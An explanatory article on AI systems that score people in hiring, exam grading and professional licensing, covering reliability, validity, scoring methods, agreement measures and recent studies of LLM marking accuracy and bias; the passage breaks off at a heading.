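# AI systems as judges of human merit in hiring, grading and professional licensing

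## What does it mean for an AI system to judge merit?

An AI assessor is any AI system that scores, ranks or recommends people for a job, grade, certificate or licence. Employers use AI assessors to sort applications and run first interviews. Schools and exam boards use them to mark written answers, and testing organisations use them to help score tests for certificates and licences. Some assessors are statistical models fitted to past marks or past hires. Others are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can read and write. A recruiter or examiner can give an LLM a CV or essay and ask for a judgment. In each case the institution wants to assess merit, meaning the qualities or achievements that people believe make someone deserve a position, grade or honour.

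Judging merit involves several different acts, as the example of an invented candidate, Ruth, shows. At nineteen she writes an economics essay in an exam, and an AI assessor gives it 14 marks out of 20. Three years later she applies for a junior post at an accounting firm. The firm's software compares her CV with the job description, returns a match of 71 out of 100 and ranks her 22nd among 250 applicants. The firm interviews the top thirty and hires her. After some years of work she sits the test for a licence to sign audits. An AI assessor marks her written answers. Her total is 74, and she needed 75, the cut score, to pass.

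In the exam, the AI assessor's task is to measure something the essay already displays, such as command of economics, and its mark should reflect that. Testing specialists call the quality an assessment is meant to measure its construct. An economist who doubts Ruth's 14 can read the essay and argue about the mark.

The accounting firm wants to predict how well she will do the work and has little interest in her CV as a piece of writing. It will find out how well people do the work only if it hires them. If the software ranked a better accountant 140th, the firm will probably never know.

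The licence test involves a decision as well as a measurement. Ruth scored 74 and failed because the licensing body had set the pass mark at 75, which it chose by weighing the harm of licensing an incompetent auditor against the harm of turning away a competent one. If the body had chosen 73, she would have passed with the same answers.

Ruth passes at the second attempt, and banks and clients who have never seen her answers now treat her as a qualified auditor. Her licence is a credential, meaning a grade, certificate, degree or licence with which an institution vouches for a person to strangers. It also gives her social standing, the rank or esteem that others recognise her as having. An AI assessor's score cannot confer standing on its own. Clients already trust the licensing body, and the law may reserve some work for the people it licenses, but a score of 80 from an unknown program would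 do nothing for Ruth. No society yet treats AI scores as the main source of social standing. They feed into credentials and jobs that human institutions hand out, and any account of a larger role is a projection.

Commercial products often combine these acts. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on recruitment AI, Zhao and Wei (2026) warn against treating all these acts as one "AI match score". A recruitment system may find candidates, estimate whether they meet the stated requirements, predict whether they will reply, or recommend an interview, and each needs its own evidence. A program may copy degrees and dates correctly from CVs but miss good people in a pool of thousands. Even if it can complete a headhunting task, it may be a poor basis for choosing whom to employ.

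### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent scores are when the same work is scored again. Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular use of a score, so it is a property of that use, not of the test itself. A student's essay mark might be good evidence of what she knows about economics but poor evidence of how she would handle an audit.

A score can be reliable and still invalid. Suppose a program gives one mark for every 50 words, up to 20 marks. Ruth argues her case in 500 words and gets 10. A classmate pads the same argument out to 1,000 words and gets 20. The marks are reliable because the program will always give these essays the same marks, but they are invalid as a measure of writing ability, though they would work well for checking a word limit. The classmate has also found a way to game the program, which means raising a score without improving the quality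 it should measure.

Reliability still matters, because it limits how valid a score can be. If one examiner gives an essay 12 and another gives it 16, at least one of them is wrong. In classical test theory, the standard mathematics of test scores, the correlation between a score and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A reliability of 0.64 caps the correlation at 0.8. More consistent scoring raises the cap, but the actual correlation may stay at zero, as it could with the word counter.

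The most direct evidence for a hiring score is criterion validity, which is how well the score tracks an outcome that matters, such as later job performance. The accounting firm could compare its match scores with supervisors' ratings two years later. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, use the term more narrowly, for how often an LLM picks the stronger of two CVs. They wrote pairs of CVs in which one candidate had all the relevant qualifications of the other and some more. They also tested discriminant validity, which requires that irrelevant facts, such as a candidate's name, make no difference. An LLM that does well on both tests has read the CVs properly, which Castleman and colleagues call a necessary but not a sufficient condition. Their tests cannot show whether the candidate with the stronger CV would do the job better. They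 also point out that a model can be "consistent yet invalid", as the word counter is.

### Why institutions use scores

A shopkeeper can hire a neighbour's daughter without a score, but a firm that recruits auditors from forty universities has never met most of its applicants, and neither have the clients who will later rely on the ones it hires. The firm and its clients need a short summary from a source they trust, in a form that lets them compare people when no one has observed them all. Grades and licences provided such summaries long before AI.

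Applications also outnumber the people available to read them. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a study by Harvard Business School and Accenture, reports an average of almost 120 applicants per job posting in the early 2010s and 250 per corporate posting by the end of the decade. Companies typically interviewed four to six of those 250, so about 98 of every 100 applicants were not interviewed. The numbers are far higher at the largest employers. Goldman Sachs received 315,126 applications for internships in 2024, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025). Reading them at two minutes each would take one person more than five years of full-time work.

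Applicants' use of AI also gives employers more applications to read while making each one less informative. In *AI in Assessments and Evaluations* (2025), Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, describes institutions that receive large numbers of AI-written applications and turn to AI to assess them. It cites a finding that nearly half of job seekers use AI tools to improve their CVs. Much traditional assessment assumes that a person's writing is a fair sample of their competence, and this use of AI weakens that assumption. Policy Horizons Canada says institutions may respond with more supervised exams, group work and in-person assessment, or with still more automated sorting.

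### How widely institutions use AI assessors

The most informative recent figures on hiring come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, the American association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025. Of these, 39% worked in organisations that used AI in HR and 27% in organisations that used it in recruiting. Among the largest organisations, 60% used AI in HR, against 33% of small ones. The 27% overstates how many use AI to assess candidates, because recruiting also includes tasks such as scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements. *The Real Impact of AI in HR* (House, 2026), a summary of the same survey, lists CV screening and candidate matching among the common uses, alongside writing job postings. Of the HR professionals surveyed, 56% said their organisations do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

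It is hard to read a trend from these surveys. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a study of applicants' attitudes, cites earlier SHRM figures in which the share of organisations using AI for HR tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. The later figure of 39% does not necessarily mean a decline, because the samples and questions may differ.

US Census Bureau data provide a check from outside the HR profession. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) draws on a Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment, used AI in at least one business function, most commonly marketing, strategy and IT. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share was 50%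 to 60%, or 60% to 70% when weighted by employment. Applicants to big companies will therefore encounter AI more often than the 18% figure suggests. Older Census figures are a poor guide to hiring because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used AI only to screen CVs could truthfully have answered no.

Some estimates are much higher. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions, based on an online panel of 1,000 HR employees. The company sells help with CVs, so it has a commercial interest in applicants' worries about automatic filters. Also, a "yes" to a yes-or-no question about "using AI" can mean anything from using a ranking system to drafting an email with a chatbot.

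The most repeated figure, that about 90% of employers screen applicants with AI, rests on poor sources. Castleman and colleagues repeat it with the word "allegedly", citing a World Economic Forum article and a newspaper report. The World Economic Forum article, which presents an AI interviewer from a company called micro1, gives no source for its claim that more than 90% of employers use "some form of automated system" to filter or rank applications. The figure probably comes from *Hidden Workers*, for which Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in January and February 2020, before the current generation of LLMs. Of these, 63% said their organisation had a recruitment management system, and more than 90%, apparently of that 63%, used it to filter or rank candidates, which would be about 58% of all employers surveyed. The summary at the front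 of the study doesn't mention that the 90% covers only employers with such a system, which may be why others began applying it to all employers.

The filters were also often simple rules. Employers chose criteria such as a degree, years of experience or no gap in employment, and the software applied them. Fuller and colleagues describe such systems as powered by AI, but software that rejects anyone with a six-month gap is not judging merit. The World Economic Forum article also says that 88% of companies use AI for initial screening. In *Hidden Workers*, 88% is the share of employers who believed that their process screened out qualified applicants for high-skilled jobs. The article may have confused the two figures, though the match could be a coincidence.

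Even ordinary applicant-tracking software is less universal than the 90% figure implies. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), a hiring experiment with 1,725 respondents, 20.3% said their organisation did not use such software, and 12.1% said it handled all screening tasks. 36.3% used AI for HR purposes at least weekly.

These surveys cover employers and give no equivalent rate for grading or licensing. A percentage of institutions would reveal little there, because one exam board or licensing body can move a whole test to automated scoring, which affects every candidate who takes it. A useful measure would be the number of candidates scored this way and the share of each one's marks that came from a machine.

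### Who makes the final decision

In hiring, the employer formally decides, and most employers report that a person stays involved. HR Dive, a trade news site, reported a survey of nearly 1,400 full-time workers in which 71% said their company keeps human oversight of AI in hiring. In a poll by the CV service Resume Genius, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, only 6% of hiring managers said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Both surveys are loose measures of human involvement, but their results are consistent. In their review, Zhao and Wei found no work establishing that an AI system can safely make final employment decisions alone.

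Human oversight means less for applicants who are turned down. Of the AI-using companies in the HR Dive report, 35% reject candidates on AI recommendations at any stage, and another 39% do so only in the early stages. A human made the hire at Ruth's firm in the sense that a recruiter chose her from the thirty top-ranked applicants. But nobody read the other 220 applications, so the firm rejected those applicants on the ranking alone, even if its policy is that a human makes the final decision.

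In education, the teacher, school or exam board awards the grade, even when a program proposes the mark. Policy Horizons Canada lists a smaller human role in grading among its possible futures, and observes that universities have mostly left individual professors to work out how to assess students now that AI can write their essays. In licensing, the responsible body sets the cut score and grants or refuses the licence, and it can do so without anyone rereading a candidate's answers. The people responsible for Ruth's one-point failure had made their choices months earlier, when they approved the scoring program and set the cut score at 75.

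## How does an AI system turn a person's work into a score?

Examiners have used computers to mark essays since the 1960s, and the early methods still explain much about the current ones. All these methods, early and current, reduce a piece of writing to numbers and combine the numbers into a score. They differ in who chooses the numbers and what the score is supposed to match.

### Scoring an essay

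Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Computers then could count the uncommon words in a pupil's essay but could not determine whether the pupil had chosen an apt word. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page called the qualities a human marker cares about "trins" and the countable stand-ins for them "proxes".

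The project collected 272 school essays, and at least four teachers judged each one. Typists punched the essays onto cards, and a program counted 30 proxes, including commas, spelling errors and the average length of words. Page then used multiple regression to find the combination of proxes that best predicted the teachers' judgments. The formula has the form

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

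where each x is a feature of the essay and each b is a weight. The regression chooses the weights that make the squared differences between predicted and human scores as small as possible in total. An invented version with three features might be

score = −8 + 0.8 × (hundreds of words) + 4 × (average letters per word) − 0.5 × (spelling errors)

If Ruth's economics essay has 500 words, an average of 4.75 letters per word and two spelling errors, it scores −8 + 4 + 19 − 1 = 14. Another 500 correctly spelled words of the same average length would raise the score to 18, regardless of their content.

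In Page's data, the best single predictor of the teachers' judgments was how much word length varied within an essay, with a correlation of 0.53. Teachers weren't marking this variation, but it probably predicted their judgments because pupils with large vocabularies mix long words with short ones. Together, the 30 proxes had a correlation of 0.71 with the judgments, even though the programs largely ignored word order and would have given an essay much the same mark if its sentences had been shuffled.

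The testing organisation ETS began using a more refined program, e-rater, commercially in February 1999, according to *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025). It measured features of grammar, usage, style and organisation, and still combined them by regression. Attali and Burstein, in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, write that such systems "do not actually read and understand essays as humans do". Experts can also set the weights. Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007), in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, compared statistical weights with weights set by committees of writing experts. The committees could decide how much organisation should count, instead of relying on a regression to estimate how much it had counted with past markers.

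Neural networks removed the need to choose features by hand. A network converts the words into numbers and adjusts a very large number of internal weights until its predictions come close to the human marks. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) dates an influential version to 2016. Developers later took existing language models and trained them further on marked essays, which is known as fine-tuning. This can work with few examples. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes a GPT-3.5 model, fine-tuned on 480 essays from the TOEFL English test, that outperformed the more capable GPT-4 without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also teach a model the marking scale. In *When Rubrics Change* (2026), it raised a small Llama model's accuracy only from 37% to 40%, but the model learned to use the full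 range of marks.

An examiner can use an LLM to score essays without giving it any marked examples. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on essays from Estonia's 2024 trial national exams. Each LLM received a single input containing the rubric, some context about the task and the pupil's essay, and returned a score with a short reason. The rubric has nine criteria, each worth 0 to 3 points. Some involve counting errors, while others require judgment, such as whether the title is captivating.

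### Scoring an applicant

A CV has no fixed layout, so hiring software usually begins by extracting facts such as employers, dates, qualifications and skills. It also maps different wordings, such as "bookkeeping" and "maintaining ledgers", to a standard term. Zhao and Wei warn that a model can return a correctly formatted record with the wrong contents. They recommend linking each fact to the passage it came from and marking missing facts as unknown. For example, if Ruth's CV doesn't mention her right to work in the country, the software should record it as unknown, because recording "no" would be making up a fact about her.

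The next step is often to compare the CV with the job description. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of usually hundreds of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A common measure of how close two vectors are is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, (1, 0) for the job description and (1, 1) for Ruth's CV. Then a · b is 1, the lengths are 1 and √2, and the similarity is 0.71. The firm's software could display this as 71 out of 100. That score would mean only that her CV and the job description are about similar things, not that she has a 71% chance of doing the job well.

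Vector matching can connect "prepared year-end accounts" with "financial reporting", which a keyword search would miss. Keyword search is better for exact credentials and rare technical terms, so many systems use both.

An employer can also ask an LLM for a judgment. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tells the model to act as an HR hiring manager and answer with one word, "yes" or "no", on whether to call the candidate. The form of the question affects how much of the information in the CV the answer reflects. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four LLMs on 210 artificial CVs for 14 jobs in India. The study removed required qualifications from some CVs, added desirable ones to others, and asked for the judgment in six ways: a yes or no, a mark from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two CVs and a ranking of four.

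Roy and colleagues found that scores out of 100 changed the most when required qualifications were removed from an application. For a software engineering job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after three were removed, but the same model recommended shortlisting every version when asked for a yes or no. With a checklist, models caught between 26% and 87% of the missing requirements, depending on the model.

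AI-led interviews add spoken or typed answers to the evidence. The system asks questions, may follow up on the replies, and produces a transcript that an LLM can score against a rubric, much as it would an essay. Zhao and Wei describe one system that combines the transcript with the CV, the job description and recruiters' feedback, then compares candidates in a kind of tournament. An employer can also use AI only to conduct the interview. In the large field experiment that Zhao and Wei review, human recruiters evaluated the candidates the AI had interviewed and decided whom to hire.

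### The target a system learns

Every learned system described so far, except a prompted LLM, needs examples labeled with the right answers, and its developers have to decide what counts as a right answer. This is probably their most important choice, because the system will reproduce the errors in those answers and will still look accurate when they test it against the same kind of answers.

Essay-scoring systems are mostly trained on human ratings. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) describe training as a search for the feature weights that best predict those ratings. But human markers are inconsistent, and Education Week (1995) reported that two judges' marks typically correlate at only about 0.50 or 0.60. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, two people mark each essay independently, yet Karjus and colleagues report that 60% of the 96 appeals in 2024 led to a higher score.

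Averaging several markers' scores reduces random disagreement but leaves any habits the markers share. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between human scores and word counts in a large set of American school essays. The longer essays may well have been better, but a system trained on those scores would learn to reward length even when it didn't make an essay better. The scores of an LLM without such training had a correlation of 0.47 with word counts on the same essays. On a set of essays by learners of English, the LLM's correlation was higher than the humans', at 0.33 compared with 0.18, so leaving out the human scores does not reliably remove the link with length.

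In hiring, past decisions are the most plentiful target for a model to predict. A job platform records who clicked, applied and got hired, and a developer can train a model to predict any of these. Clicks are common but are weak evidence of ability, while hires are rare and come late. Zhao and Wei point out that a person who didn't apply may have missed the advertisement, not wanted the job or expected a rejection. Even a hire shows only whom a recruiter chose. If the recruiters at Ruth's firm have always favoured graduates of three universities, a model trained on their choices will favour them too. It will also predict the firm's past hires very well, which the firm might mistake for evidence that the model finds good accountants.

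Later job performance is closer to what an employer wants to know, but a firm that has never employed anyone without an accounting degree has no data on how such people would perform. Its performance measure may also be a supervisor's opinion, which has errors too, and a good employee who left after two months may appear in the data as a failure. Records are often incomplete. In the field experiment on AI interviews, only some of the hires had performance data.

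When an institution prompts an LLM to score work, the LLM's standards for good work and for each mark come from its general training, not from a target the institution chose. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLMs mark the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient LLM averaged 30 points above the human reference marks, and the harshest averaged 189 points below. Yet all 12 had correlations with the human marks between 0.47 and 0.56, so an exam board that looked only at correlations would have missed this 219-point difference. Using 100 human-marked essays to correct each LLM's average harshness reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, but this correction makes human marks the standard again, including any faults they have.

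### One application from filter to interview

The accounting firm uses several of these methods on Ruth's application. The recruiter first sets fixed requirements, such as an accounting degree and the right to work. Suppose 40 of the 250 applicants don't meet them and the software puts those 40 at the bottom of the list. Ruth meets the requirements, but she could have been among the 40 if the software had misread a date or her degree.

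The software then scores the other 210 against the job description. Ruth gets 71 and comes 22nd. The score hasn't affected her yet, and the firm can still choose how to use it.

The score becomes a decision when the firm takes the top thirty applicants. If the applicant in 30th place has 69 and the one in 31st has 68, the second is rejected, although nobody has concluded that a person with 68 would be a poor accountant. The firm rejects that applicant and the 179 ranked lower because it has time for only thirty interviews.

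A recruiter opens the thirty applications only after these steps. Zhao and Wei make the general point that even a perfect ranking method cannot recover a candidate whom an earlier step has removed. The losses also compound, so if a filter, a search and a ranking each keep 90% of the best applicants they receive, only about 73% reach the recruiter.

Earlier steps can also affect later judgments. Some systems have an LLM summarise the CV before another model scores it. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), researchers changed only the name on a CV and looked at the cases where the summary's evaluative wording varied most. With the full summary, the same candidate's scores differed by two points or more in 15.2% of these cases, compared with a baseline of 7.2% for scoring the CV itself.

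### Why the same work gets different scores

An LLM produces a score the same way it produces any other text. It calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far, and the system picks one. Anything that changes those probabilities can change the score, even if the candidate's work stays the same.

The prompt is the most obvious influence on the score. Kucia and colleagues compared a short prompt, which gave only the scale and the names of the qualities to mark, with one that included the full rubric. For a single overall mark out of six, the full rubric moved the best model's average from 0.39 below the human score to 0.05 below it. For six separate marks out of five, the full rubric made the model harsher, and its average went from 0.66 below the human score to 0.83 below. More detailed instructions don't always bring scores closer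 to human ones, so an exam board has to test the wording it will use.

When a prompt contains more than one candidate, their order affects the model's choice, because swapping two CVs gives the model a different text to continue. All four LLMs that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. Two of them favoured the weaker CV when the stronger one came first. An employer can run each comparison in both orders and treat contradictory answers as a tie. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring each CV separately and comparing the scores, which works only if the model uses its scale consistently.

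Repeated runs differ mainly because of a setting called temperature. At zero, the system always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it draws at random according to the probabilities. If a model gives "14" a probability of 60% and "15" a probability of 40%, sampling at those probabilities will give Ruth 15 in about two runs out of five. Even at zero, a hosted model may give different results. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gives two reasons: providers process many requests together, and some models send different pieces of text through different parts of the network.

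The effect on marks can be noticeable. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) graded the homework of 23 machine-learning students five times with each of four OpenAI models. GPT-4.1, which allows a temperature of zero, gave 65% of the students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than one point. GPT-5, which did not allow a temperature below 1, gave only 13% the same total, and one student's varied by five points. Newer models still have this problem. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) tested some on projects that LLMs wrote and revised, and 51% of the score changes in the third round were within the grader's own noise. Averaging several runs makes a score more consistent, but Sunkavalli found that it does not bring a harsh grader closer to the human standard.

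Model updates can have much larger effects. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average mark shifted in every pair, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, asked 20 LLMs to review research papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of the main sample worth accepting. Opus 5.5, released in September, rated 12% of the same papers worth accepting when given the same prompt. Human reviewers' ratings were favourable 31% of the time. The main sample had only 24 papers, but the gap between the two versions was still 52 percentage points on 183 papers drawn at random. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on only one of the 24 papers.

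Guo traced part of the change to the written critiques. Guo removed all scores from them and had models rate the papers from the critiques alone. The newer version's critiques led to acceptance 35 percentage points less often. In neutral rewrites of the critiques, the newer version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older one. Most of the extra faults seem to have been real, since another LLM found support in the papers for 83% of the newer version's points, compared with 87% of the older version's. The newer version reviewed papers more thoroughly, and its standard for acceptance had also changed.

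The two Opus versions still ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on a further 57 papers. An update is therefore less of a risk for an employer that interviews the top thirty than for a body with a fixed cut score, as long as one version scores the whole pool. Ruth failed her licence test by one mark, and a shift of 133 points in 1,000 would be about 13 marks on that test. Institutions can check for such shifts by having each new version mark the same old essays. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest, of 19 points, required about 100.

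## Do AI marks for essays and exams measure good work?

To check the AI's 14 out of 20 for Ruth's economics essay, an exam board can only have an examiner mark the same essay and compare the two marks, because it has no separate record of how much economics she knows. Almost all the evidence on AI marking comes from comparisons like this, so its value depends on how researchers measure agreement and how good the examiners' marks are.

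### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of essays that get the same mark from both markers. It treats a near miss like a gross error, and it gives credit for agreement by luck. Most studies therefore use quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E)

The sums run over every possible pair of marks, such as a 1 from the examiner and a 2 from the AI assessor. O is the number of essays that received that pair. E is the number expected to receive it if both markers kept their own totals of each mark but assigned the marks to essays at random. The weight w is the squared distance between the two marks, so it is 0 for identical marks, 1 for marks one apart and 4 for marks two apart.

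Suppose an examiner and an AI assessor each mark 100 essays from 0 to 2:

| | AI gives 0 | AI gives 1 | AI gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner gives 0 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| Examiner gives 1 | 4 | 42 | 4 | 50 |
| Examiner gives 2 | 2 | 4 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

The examiner and the AI agree on 80 of the 100 essays. They differ by one mark on 16 essays and by two marks on 4, so the upper sum, which adds the squared differences, is 16 + (4 × 4) = 32. The lower sum uses the differences expected by chance. The examiner gives 20% of essays a mark of 0 and the AI gives 30% a mark of 2, so 6 essays in 100 would get that pair of marks by chance. The same calculation for every pair gives 50 essays one mark apart and 12 two marks apart, for a lower sum of 50 + (12 × 4) = 98. Kappa is 1 − 32/98, or 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

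If the AI gave every essay a 1, it would still match the examiner on half of them. Kappa would rightly be 0, since identical marks contain no information about which essays are better.

Kappa also depends on how much the candidates' marks vary. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, averaged the marks of three LLMs on psychology assignments from three British universities. At both Cambridge and Nottingham, the averaged LLM mark differed from the human mark by a mean of 5.2 points out of 100. Yet kappa was 0.61 at Cambridge and 0.42 at Nottingham, partly because the human marks at Nottingham were closer together. An exam board therefore can't apply the minimum acceptable kappa from one exam to another.

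### Human markers as the yardstick

Exam boards already accept a mark from any trained examiner. If an AI's marks differ from an examiner's no more than a second examiner's would, using the AI does not seem to make marking less consistent. Studies therefore compare AI–human agreement with human–human agreement.

Human markers often disagree. Corsi and colleagues cite older research on British psychology degrees, in which two people marked the same work. On compulsory courses, the correlation between their marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, a third examiner reads any essay on which the first two differ by more than 30%. According to Karjus and colleagues, this happened to 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. In 2023, 51% of 69 appeals by candidates raised the score.

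Matching this standard does not show that a program measures good work. Where examiners correlate at only 0.47, a program can do equally well and still be a poor guide to the quality of a given essay. Two markers can also reach the same mark for different reasons. If an examiner gives Ruth 14 for her argument and a program gives her 14 for her vocabulary, they would disagree about a classmate who argues well in clumsy prose. Better evidence would come from comparing marks with something else the student can do, such as explaining the argument aloud or passing the next course. None of the studies below made this comparison.

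### How closely LLMs match human marks

The Estonian study comes closest to a real national exam. Karjus and colleagues had five OpenAI and Google models from 2024 and 2025 mark 781 ninth-grade trial essays, with a separate request for each of the nine criteria. Two of the models also marked 764 twelfth-grade essays. On the 27-point scale, the best model's total for ninth graders differed from the average of the two human marks by 2.66 points, and the worst model's by 4.24. Twelfth-grade essays were harder to mark. GPT-4.1 gave them 4.68 points more than the examiners, whose average was 13.92, and telling it to be stricter reduced the excess only to 4.27.

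Between 36% and 68% of the models' total marks fell within the human range, depending on the model and grade, yet Karjus and colleagues conclude that the models always stayed within it. The range was also generous. They added up the lower human mark on every criterion to get the bottom and the higher mark to get the top, which usually gives a wider gap than the one between two examiners' totals. Their other comparison favours the examiners because it measures each examiner's distance from an average that includes that examiner's own mark, which halves the measured disagreement between the two.

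LLMs tend to do better at giving an essay one overall mark than at marking its qualities separately. Kucia and colleagues tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on almost 40,000 essays from three collections. With the best model and prompt, kappa was 0.60 for overall marks on American school essays. For separate marks on two collections by learners of English, it was 0.32 and 0.41. The model came fairly close to human markers on how well an essay held together, with a kappa of 0.57. For grammar, kappa was 0.20, and its marks were about one point below the human marks on a five-point scale. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human markers forgive errors when the meaning is clear. The type of mark may not explain the whole gap, since the overall and separate marks came from different essays by different students.

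Corsi and colleagues tested more recent models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 761 assignments that university staff had marked for students' degrees. They tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best prompt for each model and tested it on the rest. The highest kappa that any model or combination of models reached was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. Each model put 55% to 62% of the Cambridge assignments in the same degree class as the human marker, but only 34% to 37% of those at Manchester Metropolitan. Differences in the mix of grades explained only about an eighth of the gap in accuracy between these two universities. A good result at one university is therefore weak evidence that a model will mark well at another, even in the same subject.

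All three models bunched their marks in the middle. When human marks for two assignments were 10 points apart, the models' marks were only 2.5 to 3 points apart on average. The models' combined mark was 11.6 points above the human marks for work that humans had marked below 50, and 11.9 points below them for first-class work, which starts at 70. Some bunching would occur even with a perfect machine, because very high human marks are partly luck, but luck can't explain all of it. If human markers correlate at 0.47, a marker free of random error would still spread its marks about 69% as widely as they do, whereas the model with the narrowest spread reached only 46%.

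The bunching was also hard to remove. Explicitly telling the models to avoid it didn't make any of them more accurate, and stretching the marks afterwards increased the average error. Using a panel of three models didn't solve the problem either. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. A university that uses a second LLM to check the first could easily mistake a shared error for confirmation.

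### Partly right answers

In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) had four instructors and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, mark 20 handwritten answers to a physics problem about a stone thrown from a roof. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all markers give the same scores. For the first ten answers, it was 0.88 among the instructors and 0.89 with GPT-4o included.

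These figures are less impressive than they look. The statistic describes the average of all the markers, so one machine among five markers can't change it much. The good agreement came from answers that were clearly right or clearly wrong. On the three middling answers, the figure for the instructors alone was 0.28, though three answers are too few for a firm estimate.

For the other ten answers, Tang and colleagues replaced the broad rubric with a checklist of specific steps. The instructors' figure for middling answers was now 0.89. The checklist probably helped, but the answers were different and the instructors had also had more practice. Adding one example of a full-mark answer to GPT-4o's prompt made its marking much worse. The instructors gave one student an average of 14.5 out of 20. GPT-4o's average for that student was between 9 and 13 without the example, and between 3 and 6 with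 it.

Repeating the marking does not reveal errors that the model makes every time. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen each score 996 short science answers three times. Reliability across the three runs was at least 0.977 for every model. At a fixed pass level, the models correctly sorted 83% to 85% of the answers into right and wrong. But only about 250 of the answers were right, so a program that failed every answer would have been correct 75% of the time. Qianwen rejected half of the right answers. All three models misjudged the same 89 answers, and a teacher could not have spotted those errors from the models' very consistent scores.

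### Do the marks reward surface features?

The oldest objection to machine marking is that it rewards features that are easy to detect, such as long words and complicated sentences, and misses what makes the work good. Critics of earlier systems demonstrated this with nonsense essays that scored well. LLMs take in far more of a text than those systems did, but the objection still partly applies to them.

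Corsi and colleagues measured 33 surface features of each assignment, including vocabulary, sentence structure, errors and length. Together with the university, these features explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks but only 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Complex sentences raised the machine marks but had no detectable effect on the human ones. Part of the gap arises because human marks contain more random error, which no feature can predict. A correction based on the lowest published correlation between human markers would raise the human figure to about 24%. This is still below the 32% to 37% for individual models, so the models probably rely more on the surface of the writing than human markers do. Because these features vary with a student's language background, this reliance could affect some groups more than others.

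Other results favour the LLMs. In the American school essays that Kucia and colleagues used, human marks followed length more closely than the best LLM's marks did. Zhao and Li compared LLMs with a formula based on an answer's length and the words it shared with the model answer. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the formula would score the right one higher about 76% of the time, and the LLMs would do so 87% to 91% of the time. The LLMs also gave low scores to answers that contradicted the model answer, even though such answers can share many of its words. These results show that LLMs respond to meaning when they mark short factual answers.

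Human markers are inconsistent too, as defenders of machine marking point out and the Estonian and British figures show. A student whose mark depends on which examiner reads the script has a real grievance. But this only partly answers the objection to machine marking, because random differences between examiners favour no particular way of writing. A machine that favours complex sentences does so on every script, which also gives students a reason to write that way. Human markers have shared preferences as well, so a board has to find out what each kind of marker rewards, and it can't learn this from agreement figures alone.

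### Texas

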